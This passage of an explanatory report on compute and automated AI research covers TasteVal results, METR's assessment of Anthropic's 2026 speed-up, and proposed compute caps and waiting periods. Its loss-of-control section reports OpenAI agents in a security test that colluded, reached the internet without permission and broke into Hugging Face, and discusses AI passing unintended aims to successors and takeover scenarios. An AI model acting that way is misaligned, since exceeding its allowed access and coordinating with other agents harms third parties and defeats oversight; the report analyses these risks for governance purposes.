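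The true requirements were higher, because papers rarely report failed attempts. If only one project in a hundred succeeded, the 870 projects would produce about nine useful ideas. The estimates also exclude most later checks that a method still helps in large models, and everything that companies keep secret. However, researchers with less compute would have tried to use it more carefully. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though the record covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning now uses much more compute than it did when researchers developed these methods.

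### Whether better thinking saves compute

*TasteVal*, the test of experimental skill, has eight tasks. In each one, the AI being tested proposes experiments, a separate AI system codes and runs them, and the AI being tested decides what to try next. The budget is 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

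The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 relative to the experts (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could match their results with less than half the compute. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The recent rate amounts to a 16-fold gain in a year, several times faster than companies are adding hardware.

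The models' final results have improved much more slowly. When they use the whole budget, their score relative to the experts has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Automated researchers are quickly getting better at reaching a good result with less compute, but this doesn't mean that their best results will improve as much.

Part of the reason may be that the models mostly combine or adjust known methods. The benchmark's developers examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

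#### Thinking longer and predicting results

To test whether extra thinking helps, the developers made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began writing down predictions and deciding in advance what would make it stop an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, and the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

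Researchers can also save compute by predicting a result well enough to skip the experiment. *TasteVal* tested how well models can do this, using 1,173 experiments whose scores the developers already knew. It compared the models with a simple baseline, which guesses that each experiment will score the same as the one before it. The best models had closed about half the gap between that baseline and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030. Models' ability to replace experiments with predictions has therefore improved much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

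The models were also worse than the best people at distinguishing real improvements from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated a run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

These tasks are easier to learn from than most research at an AI company, because each has a quick and reliable score. When the developers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. The experiments were also tiny by AI companies' standards. A multiplier of 2.3 would shorten the 300-year wait in the earlier example to 130 years, whereas making each test a hundred times smaller would shorten it to three years.

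### Experiments that could settle the question

A company could measure substitution directly by giving research teams different amounts of compute at random, as Ho and Whitfill propose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the number of researchers as well. Random assignment would remove a basic problem with the spending data, where successful companies tend to hire more people and buy more chips at the same time.

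An experiment to measure how well labour substitutes for compute would need to give teams very different amounts of one or the other. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling a team's labour speeds up its progress 1.41-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 1, and 1.38-fold when it is about 0.7. No realistic experiment could detect that difference. Cutting a team's compute to a hundredth would slow it 10-fold if the elasticity is 1 and about 26-fold if it is about 0.7, and would also free up chips for other work.

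Increasing labour a hundredfold would be just as informative but impractical with human staff. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company could use AIs as researchers instead, which would cost less and would test the kind of labour that matters for an explosion. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers could show whether people or chips are scarcer at companies today. But answers about doubling would provide little evidence about the elasticity, for the same reason that a small experiment would provide little.

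These trials would also need to test whether methods found with little compute still work in large training runs. Researchers could take the best methods from teams with small and large compute budgets and test them all in increasingly large runs. If the small-budget methods kept their gains, companies could rely on small experiments. If those gains faded while the gains from large-budget methods grew, the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model would look more accurate.

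Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. If most software progress came from data, they would think an intelligence explosion less likely. They doubt that experiments will fully resolve the debate, because testing a method at the frontier requires the compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

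## How much of the 2026 speed-up came from AI and how much from compute

During 2026, Anthropic's researchers got far more help from AI, and its models began to improve about twice as fast as before. Its supply of chips was also growing quickly, so people disagree about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

### How much research AI does now

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

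Claude leading a quarter of the work doesn't alone make research much faster. If Claude's 26 per cent took up none of the researchers' time, and they did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, the company's research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For research to go five times as fast, people would have to do their 74 per cent 3.7 times as fast, with AI as an assistant. The 1.35 figure would be lower if Claude led some work that nobody would otherwise have done.

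Anthropic published the estimate along with measurements of how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. The share is rising so fast that small errors in it may soon not matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

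AI does less well on tests of original research. Epoch AI's early answer from InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can innovate, is "No". Similarly, in *TasteVal*, no model's final submission had a major component that was new to the research literature. In the autumn of 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

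These findings are compatible with the 26 per cent figure, because much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and adjusting known methods. AI could lead much of that work while people still supply the most important ideas.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR based its view on the closest look outsiders have had at how AI affects research inside a leading company. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that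 METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement of the speed-up uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

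Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models and rose to 1.9 with the addition of recent internal models.

The choice of analysis matters more, since other reasonable methods gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between this and the figure for Anthropic's models alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

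The benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and nobody knows whether Anthropic's models improved as quickly at messier work. The best models also get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the earlier acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people who had made the advances behind Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, and attributed the gains to human research. Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's research in February, so the 1.9-fold average covers several months in which AI could have contributed only as an assistant.

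#### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR says the evidence it saw but couldn't describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

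Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is some reason to trust its judgement. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which disputes part of the company's August account. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Still, much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR's own team disagreed about some of it.

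### What METR found about compute

METR's public findings about compute are short, and they concern two different things.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether a one-off increase in training compute was behind the rapid progress of 2026. METR later "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

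METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute that would keep Anthropic from accelerating further over the next twelve months. This is evidence against the view that a chip shortage is about to halt the speed-up. But METR could have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic were able to buy enough chips to keep up with its researchers' demand, so the finding doesn't show what would happen without the extra chips.

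Neither finding covers how much Anthropic's compute for experiments grew during the year of the speed-up, or how much that growth contributed.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

1. *From overall progress to software.* If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. When software accounts for half of normal progress, doubling the total means that software must improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). When software accounts for two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
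2. *From software to labour.* If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays on its old path, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up. That makes it 4 to 9 times.
3. *Allowing for harder ideas.* Researchers who make discoveries faster also run out of easy ones sooner. After several months at the higher pace, they need a larger speed-up than at the start just to keep going. Cotra's best guess for the present is about 10 times.

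The third step is the hardest to quantify. If efficiency normally triples each year but has improved at 2.5 times that pace for six months, it is now 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If the returns to research effort (r) are 1.2 and no effort is duplicated, research needs twice as much input to maintain the pace. Labour is half of that input, so it has to grow fourfold, which raises the required labour speed-up from 6 to 25. If better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, a speed-up of 11 is enough. Cotra accepts that the true figure could be substantially more or less than 10.

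The starting point is at least as uncertain. The table applies the first two steps to METR's range of estimates, using the formula Greenblatt published at Redwood Research and assuming that software accounts for two-thirds of normal progress.

| Overall progress compared with the earlier rate | Software progress needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative estimate) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
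| 1.4 times (all developers' models included) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 2.4 times | 4.7 times |
| 2.9 times (highest alternative estimate) | 3.9 times | 12 times |

The calculation also treats AECI as a measure of effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If the same improvement in methods adds more points at the top of the index than at the bottom, the real acceleration is smaller than calculated.

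Cotra notes that the answer of 10 is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally reported. But staff reports have been unreliable before. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the wording may have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

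In METR's controlled test, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, which suggests a smaller speed-up. For Fable 5 to make researchers 10 times as fast as they were without AI, Opus 4.6 would have to make them 5.6 times as fast. That is well above Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model. However, Anthropic's staff have stronger internal models than the people in the test, and more compute to run them.

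### Whether the company also bought more experiments

In the second step, Cotra assumes that experiment compute followed its earlier trend. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers had become much faster would have had a strong reason to give them more chips. Some of the acceleration would then have come from the extra chips, and AI's share would fall below half.

With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute, one more chip is worth K^0.55 times as much once researchers become K times as fast. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until R&D compute has also grown K times. Software progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast.

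On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 per cent of that gain and compute for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the whole acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to R&D compute. METR attributed the other 20 per cent to neither.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, includes remarks that Anthropic staff made to METR. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Both remarks suggest that faster researchers wanted to run more experiments, but that doesn't mean they were able to.

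#### The price of more compute

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each extra chip costs as much as the last, which he concedes is probably false. If chips become more expensive as a company buys more of them, it will buy fewer, and a larger share of the speed-up will have come from AI.

The rental price of a chip rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, while Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year, so the price rose 14 per cent for each doubling of spending. If the price of an extra chip rose at that rate, a fourfold labour speed-up would lead R&D compute to grow 2.8-fold instead of fourfold, and AI's share of the acceleration would be 50 per cent.

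Chips cost more if the company has to take them away from customers. Anthropic was earning a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute, so doubling R&D compute by diverting chips from customers might double the cost of the last chip. AI's share of the speed-up would then be about 62 per cent.

According to Barlark, Tadepalli found that AI's share reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of an extra chip rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. This matches the formula if the 80 per cent is AI's share of what AI and R&D compute contributed together. AI's share of the whole acceleration would then be 64 per cent. METR's original figure would be right only if Anthropic had added no R&D compute.

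Compute's share is harder to reduce if labour and compute are strong complements. Faster researchers can then do little without more chips, so the company has reason to buy them even at a high price. In Tadepalli's version of this case, AI's share stays below 75 per cent even if the cost of an extra chip quadruples with each doubling.

#### How much compute Anthropic could have added

A company might also be slow to move chips into research, but Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading AI companies weren't constantly deciding how to allocate their compute. AI's share of the speed-up could reach 80 per cent only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment over a whole year.

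Money probably wasn't what held Anthropic back. Todd found that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than its spending on compute.

But Anthropic's spending record is hard to reconcile with a full adjustment. The company's compute spending grew 16-fold between 2023 and 2025, or fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have been spending roughly $30 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. You's estimate of the actual rate is close to $40 billion, about 1.3 times the trend. Only growth above the trend can explain an acceleration, since the earlier growth was already supporting the earlier pace.

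The table shows how much of the speed-up would come from AI at different levels of R&D compute, if AI and compute together made software progress 2.5 times as fast.

| R&D compute compared with its earlier trend | Labour speed-up needed | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3 times | 80% |
| 1.3 times (R&D keeps the same share of Anthropic's compute) | 4.3 times | 70% |
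| 1.7 times (R&D's share rises from 60 to 80 per cent) | 3.4 times | 59% |
| 2.5 times (Tadepalli's full adjustment) | 2.5 times | 44% |

The bottom row seems unattainable. R&D accounted for about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Even if the company had given all its chips to R&D, it would have had only about 2.2 times as much R&D compute as the trend implied. In the more realistic middle rows, AI's share is 59 to 70 per cent, between METR's figure and Tadepalli's.

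This calculation is uncertain because Anthropic hasn't published R&D's share of its compute for 2026, and spending is an imperfect measure of chips. More importantly, the fourfold trend might not have continued without AI. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that write code, and investors might have provided less money for data centres if those models had stopped improving. If compute would otherwise have grown more slowly, more of what Anthropic bought counts as extra, and the result moves back towards Tadepalli's 44 per cent.

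#### The weights on labour and compute

If Anthropic had made the full adjustment, AI's share would depend directly on the exponent for labour. An exponent of 0.7 would give AI 56 per cent of the acceleration, and one of 0.3 would give it 24 per cent. Even exponents of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, which Tadepalli considers implausible, would give AI only 72 per cent.

Tadepalli also infers an exponent below 0.55 from the fact that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. But spending reflects the value of having more researchers, not faster ones, so the exponent for speed could still be 0.55.

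#### Two ways of giving credit

METR and Tadepalli may disagree less about what happened than about how to describe it. Tadepalli's most charitable reading, as Barlark reports it, is that METR also credited AI with the effect of the extra compute, because the chips became more useful only once AI had made researchers faster. On that reading, AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, but part of its effect came through the extra chips.

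How much of the speed-up came from compute matters if a government limits compute. Suppose Tadepalli is right that labour and R&D compute both grew 2.5-fold relative to their earlier paths. If a cap had held R&D compute to its trend, the labour speed-up alone would have made software progress about 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. If AI provided the whole gain through labour, the same cap would have changed nothing. Tadepalli therefore thinks the evidence favours rules that restrict R&D compute.

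Whether the speed-up came from AI or from compute also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research instead of from more compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

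### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post from 22 November 2026, reports how the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has changed over time. Pre-training loss is a model's error when it predicts text it hasn't seen. It is measured before any post-training, an earlier stage of development than most benchmark scores come from. METR calculated from the data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 to 2025.

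Under ordinary scaling, progress would have slowed. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 19 per cent of the remaining avoidable error, so each increase removes less error than the one before.

More hardware alone can't plausibly explain why the loss fell faster. Suppose effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, as in the example of a company that tripled both its chips and its efficiency. For the loss to fall seven times as fast on the same curve, effective compute would have to grow at least 9⁷-fold, or nearly five million-fold, a year. OpenAI only roughly tripled its compute budget in 2026.

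A return to larger pre-training runs could explain a small part of the speed-up. OpenAI had probably cut back on pre-training for GPT-5, and going back to runs ten times as large would have caused a sudden drop in the loss. But on the same curve of loss against compute, this would add only about one extra year of ordinary improvement. Most of the speed-up probably came from better methods or data that made the curve lower or steeper.

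The loss record doesn't show how OpenAI found those improvements. AI may have helped its researchers think of them, or the researchers may have had enough chips to test many more ideas. Spending on coding agents was rising quickly at the time, and OpenAI's staff were running more experiments per person than before. The record also covers only one kind of text, and a model trained on more or better code could get much better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much at other tasks. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, so it may not have thought AI was the main cause of the 2026 improvement.

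## How compute affects the time left before loss of control becomes pressing

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Compute affects how soon this becomes a pressing risk because it affects both when AI takes over AI research and how fast AI improves after that.

### Why faster research makes control harder

Suppose a developer needs three months to find a serious fault in a model and learn how to prevent it. If research went ten times as fast as it does today, AI would improve in that time by as much as it now does in two and a half years, which is most of the progress from GPT-3.5 to o3. By then the fix might not work on the newest models.

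Fewer people would understand the work, too. Chan and colleagues warn that as researchers hand more of it to AI, they could lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. AI systems could check one another, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to make them do so.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap because AI systems produce more code and experiments for people to review, while companies may employ fewer people to review them. It could also narrow the gap because AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept.

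AI systems that do research also help build their successors. A system with aims its developers didn't intend could pass those aims on through the training data or code it writes. If people were checking less of the work by then, the unintended aims could persist through several generations of models.

In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test worked together, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This is one person's guess, but it implies that loss of control could become pressing before AI research is fully automated, whichever view of compute is right.

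### How long the interval could be

Nobody knows how much progress separates AI that can do all AI research from AI that people couldn't control. As an illustration, suppose it is three years of progress at the recent pace.

If existing hardware is enough, that much progress could take months. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that it would take four months or less at about 40 per cent, and a year or less at about 60 per cent. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues point out that AI could take over much of the research without anyone outside knowing. Satellite images of data centres would not reveal the change, because it would require no new hardware.

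If more hardware is required, AI can improve only about as fast as companies add chips, so three years' worth of progress would take about three years. An early burst of software progress could shorten that time, even with a low ceiling on the speed of research. In the earlier example, software made 22 months' worth of gains in 11 months, which would save about half a year. A slowdown in chip supply would have the opposite effect. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model where progress depends on compute alone, halving the growth of compute would double the time to six years.

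Outsiders could anticipate much of this because large data centres take about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) adds that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing the product.

If progress depends on both labour and compute, the interval depends partly on how much compute companies buy. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a tenfold labour speed-up would cut the three years to about 13 months, or to about 9 months if the company also tripled its R&D compute relative to the earlier trend. With Greenblatt's lower exponent for labour, 0.3, and no extra compute, the figure would be about 22 months. Full automation might speed up labour more than tenfold, but ideas would also get harder to find.

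| View | Time for three years' worth of progress | What sets the pace | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hardware is enough | perhaps 4 to 12 months | better software | very little |
| Labour and compute both count | about 9 to 22 months | AI's help, and the chips companies give to research | chip purchases, but not how companies use the chips |
| More hardware is required | about 2½ to 6 years | chip production, power and construction | new data centres and chip factories |

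The interval begins when AI takes over research, and forecasts of that date also vary. Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a median date of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that several of his colleagues have medians later that year. OpenAI is aiming for March 2028. If progress depends heavily on hardware, a severe slowdown in compute could delay automation by a year or more and lengthen the interval after it.

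Safeguards have to be ready for the shortest interval that is reasonably likely, because people may not know which view is right until research has already sped up. Eth and Davidson recommend monitoring for early signs of acceleration and putting strong technical safeguards in place before a company automates its research. Governments would also have little time, since Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress within a few years, during which people would have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

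### What limits on compute would do

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making models safer. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

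A government could limit the size of training runs, the compute companies use for research, or the total supply of chips. These limits would have very different effects.

#### Training runs

A cap on training runs would be the simplest to define, but it would leave most research untouched. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Models have also improved a lot without much larger runs. Barnett found that even caps on experiments probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

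A cap on the size of training runs could even make research easier. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, capping those runs would let a company with a growing stock of chips do more near-frontier experiments every year. Its released models would be smaller than they could have been, but its methods might improve faster.

#### Research compute

In the post on Anthropic's acceleration, Tadepalli attributed much of the gain to extra R&D compute and concluded that the evidence supports rules restricting that compute. In the earlier calculation, keeping R&D compute on its old trend would have cut the speed-up in overall progress from 2x to about 1.4x.

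In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli proposes a different target, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. In the model, the central estimate of the efficiency returns is only just above the level an explosion needs, so lowering them by about 6 per cent would prevent one, however fast AI learned to do new tasks. If the returns were as high as Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, they would have to fall by almost half. A regulator can't limit efficiency directly and would have to limit something that produces it, such as R&D compute. The model leaves out experiments, so it can't show how strict that limit would need to be.

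In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 companies use at most 15 per cent of their compute for research that makes AI more capable, and move the rest to customers, safety research and other uses. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

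Compute's effect on the time left depends on whether automating AI research requires more hardware. R&D took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, so capping R&D at 15 per cent would cut its share to roughly a quarter of that level.

- If more hardware is required and research labour is already plentiful, software progress would become about four times slower.
- Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, it would become about 1.9 times slower.
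- If better software can make up for missing chips, two doublings of efficiency would restore the lost experiments. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency would double every month or two once AI had fully automated research, so the cap might buy only two to four months, or somewhat more because it would slow those doublings too.

The cap would therefore buy the least time on the view that leaves the least time to begin with.

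A limit on R&D's share of compute also becomes less effective as companies buy more chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If its compute grows as fast, a cut in R&D's share from 60 to 15 per cent will be offset within a year, because 15 per cent of next year's total will equal 60 per cent of this year's.

#### Waiting periods

Some proposals limit which models can do research instead of how many chips they can use. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. A wait would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes.

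Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods for new models in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because research continued with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Waits of that length would total only 84 days even over the six further generations of models that he optimistically assumes.

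Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find that a compute cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more effect over the longer term. They would combine the two, as does SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026. From April 2027, the bill would limit the share of compute that the largest developers can use for frontier AI research and impose a waiting period on their new models. It doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, think it could provide an extra year or so if things go very well.

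#### The total supply of chips

A limit on chip production or new data centres would be harder to avoid, and it would matter most if an intelligence explosion requires more hardware. But it would take effect slowly, because companies would keep the chips they have. OpenAI and Anthropic together used no more than about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could expand at least fivefold by taking chips from everyone else. If existing hardware is enough for an intelligence explosion, a limit that began now would come too late to prevent it.

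IFP criticises a proposed ban on AI data centres because it would slow research and also prevent people from using the same hardware for other problems. IFP instead wants the United States to build more data centres at home and tighten export controls on chips, which would give the country more time to manage the risks before rivals caught up.

### Keeping track of compute

To limit research, someone must know what companies do with their chips. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would also help show whether compute is a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and consider limits on how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period.

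Larsen and Dean describe how reporting could work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which model it used and how long it ran. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

The sorting is difficult because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. A company could also label research as customer service or rent chips elsewhere. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all its compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for research might be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the cap allowed.

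Enforcing waiting periods requires the same records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could break almost any restriction on research by using unmonitored chips. Under SB 27, independent checks of companies' reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

#### An international agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describes how each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify what they are doing.

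According to the summary, this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and checks would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up with declared projects.

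That last claim depends on how much hardware AI research needs. One per cent of the world's AI chips is equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. At the rates in the earlier example, those chips could run about a million automated researchers, but none would be left for experiments. A secret project that size would soon fall behind if experiments need a lot of compute, but it could be a serious threat if they don't, especially when the declared projects were deliberately going slowly.

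Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent.

### Objections to limits

#### Limits could make later progress more sudden

The overhang argument is that if companies keep buying chips while a rule holds back their research, they will have a large stock of hardware to use when the rule ends. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes the related point that halting AI progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder, but considers pacing different because it means adjusting the speed as conditions change.

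Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold a year and a cap limits R&D to 15 per cent of it for two years. The company then has 16 times as much compute. If the cap ends and R&D returns to 60 per cent, research compute quadruples almost immediately. If the company has also learned to automate research during those two years, the feedback loop begins with 16 times the compute it would have had when the cap started.

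The argument is strongest if automating AI research requires more hardware. In that case, slow hardware growth would have kept progress gradual, but the cap would let the missing hardware build up in advance. A regulator could reduce the jump by raising the cap in small steps or by also limiting chip purchases. Chips that serve paying customers are also harder to take back than idle ones. Hardware would build up during any delay in automating research, including one caused by technical difficulties. The overhang is therefore a stronger reason to plan how a limit ends than to avoid having one. Whether the delay is worth the faster progress afterwards depends on how much developers can improve AI safety in the meantime.

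#### Better algorithms could outrun a cap

SB 27 exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Our World in Data estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 94 times that many. If efficiency triples each year, developers could match Astra below the threshold in a little over four years. If efficiency improves 2.5 times as fast, they could do so in about 20 months.

Companies could benefit from the exemption sooner than that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think a new model below the threshold could probably already beat the older, larger models that companies would have to use during a wait of several months. They want the legislature to remove or revise the exemption. A cap on all research compute would avoid this problem, but regulators would still have to lower the cap as chips became more productive.

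#### Governments could misuse the power

A government that can slow research can do so selectively. Chan and colleagues give the example of badly designed rules that hold back every company except a favoured one. IFP therefore wants early measures to avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused or putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

Published limits that apply equally to all large developers would leave less room for favouritism, and independent auditors could check that everyone followed them. But the detailed records auditors need would also reveal a lot to a government about each company's research. Doing nothing carries a similar danger, because a company or government that alone had far better AI could escape the usual checks on its power.

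#### Delay has costs

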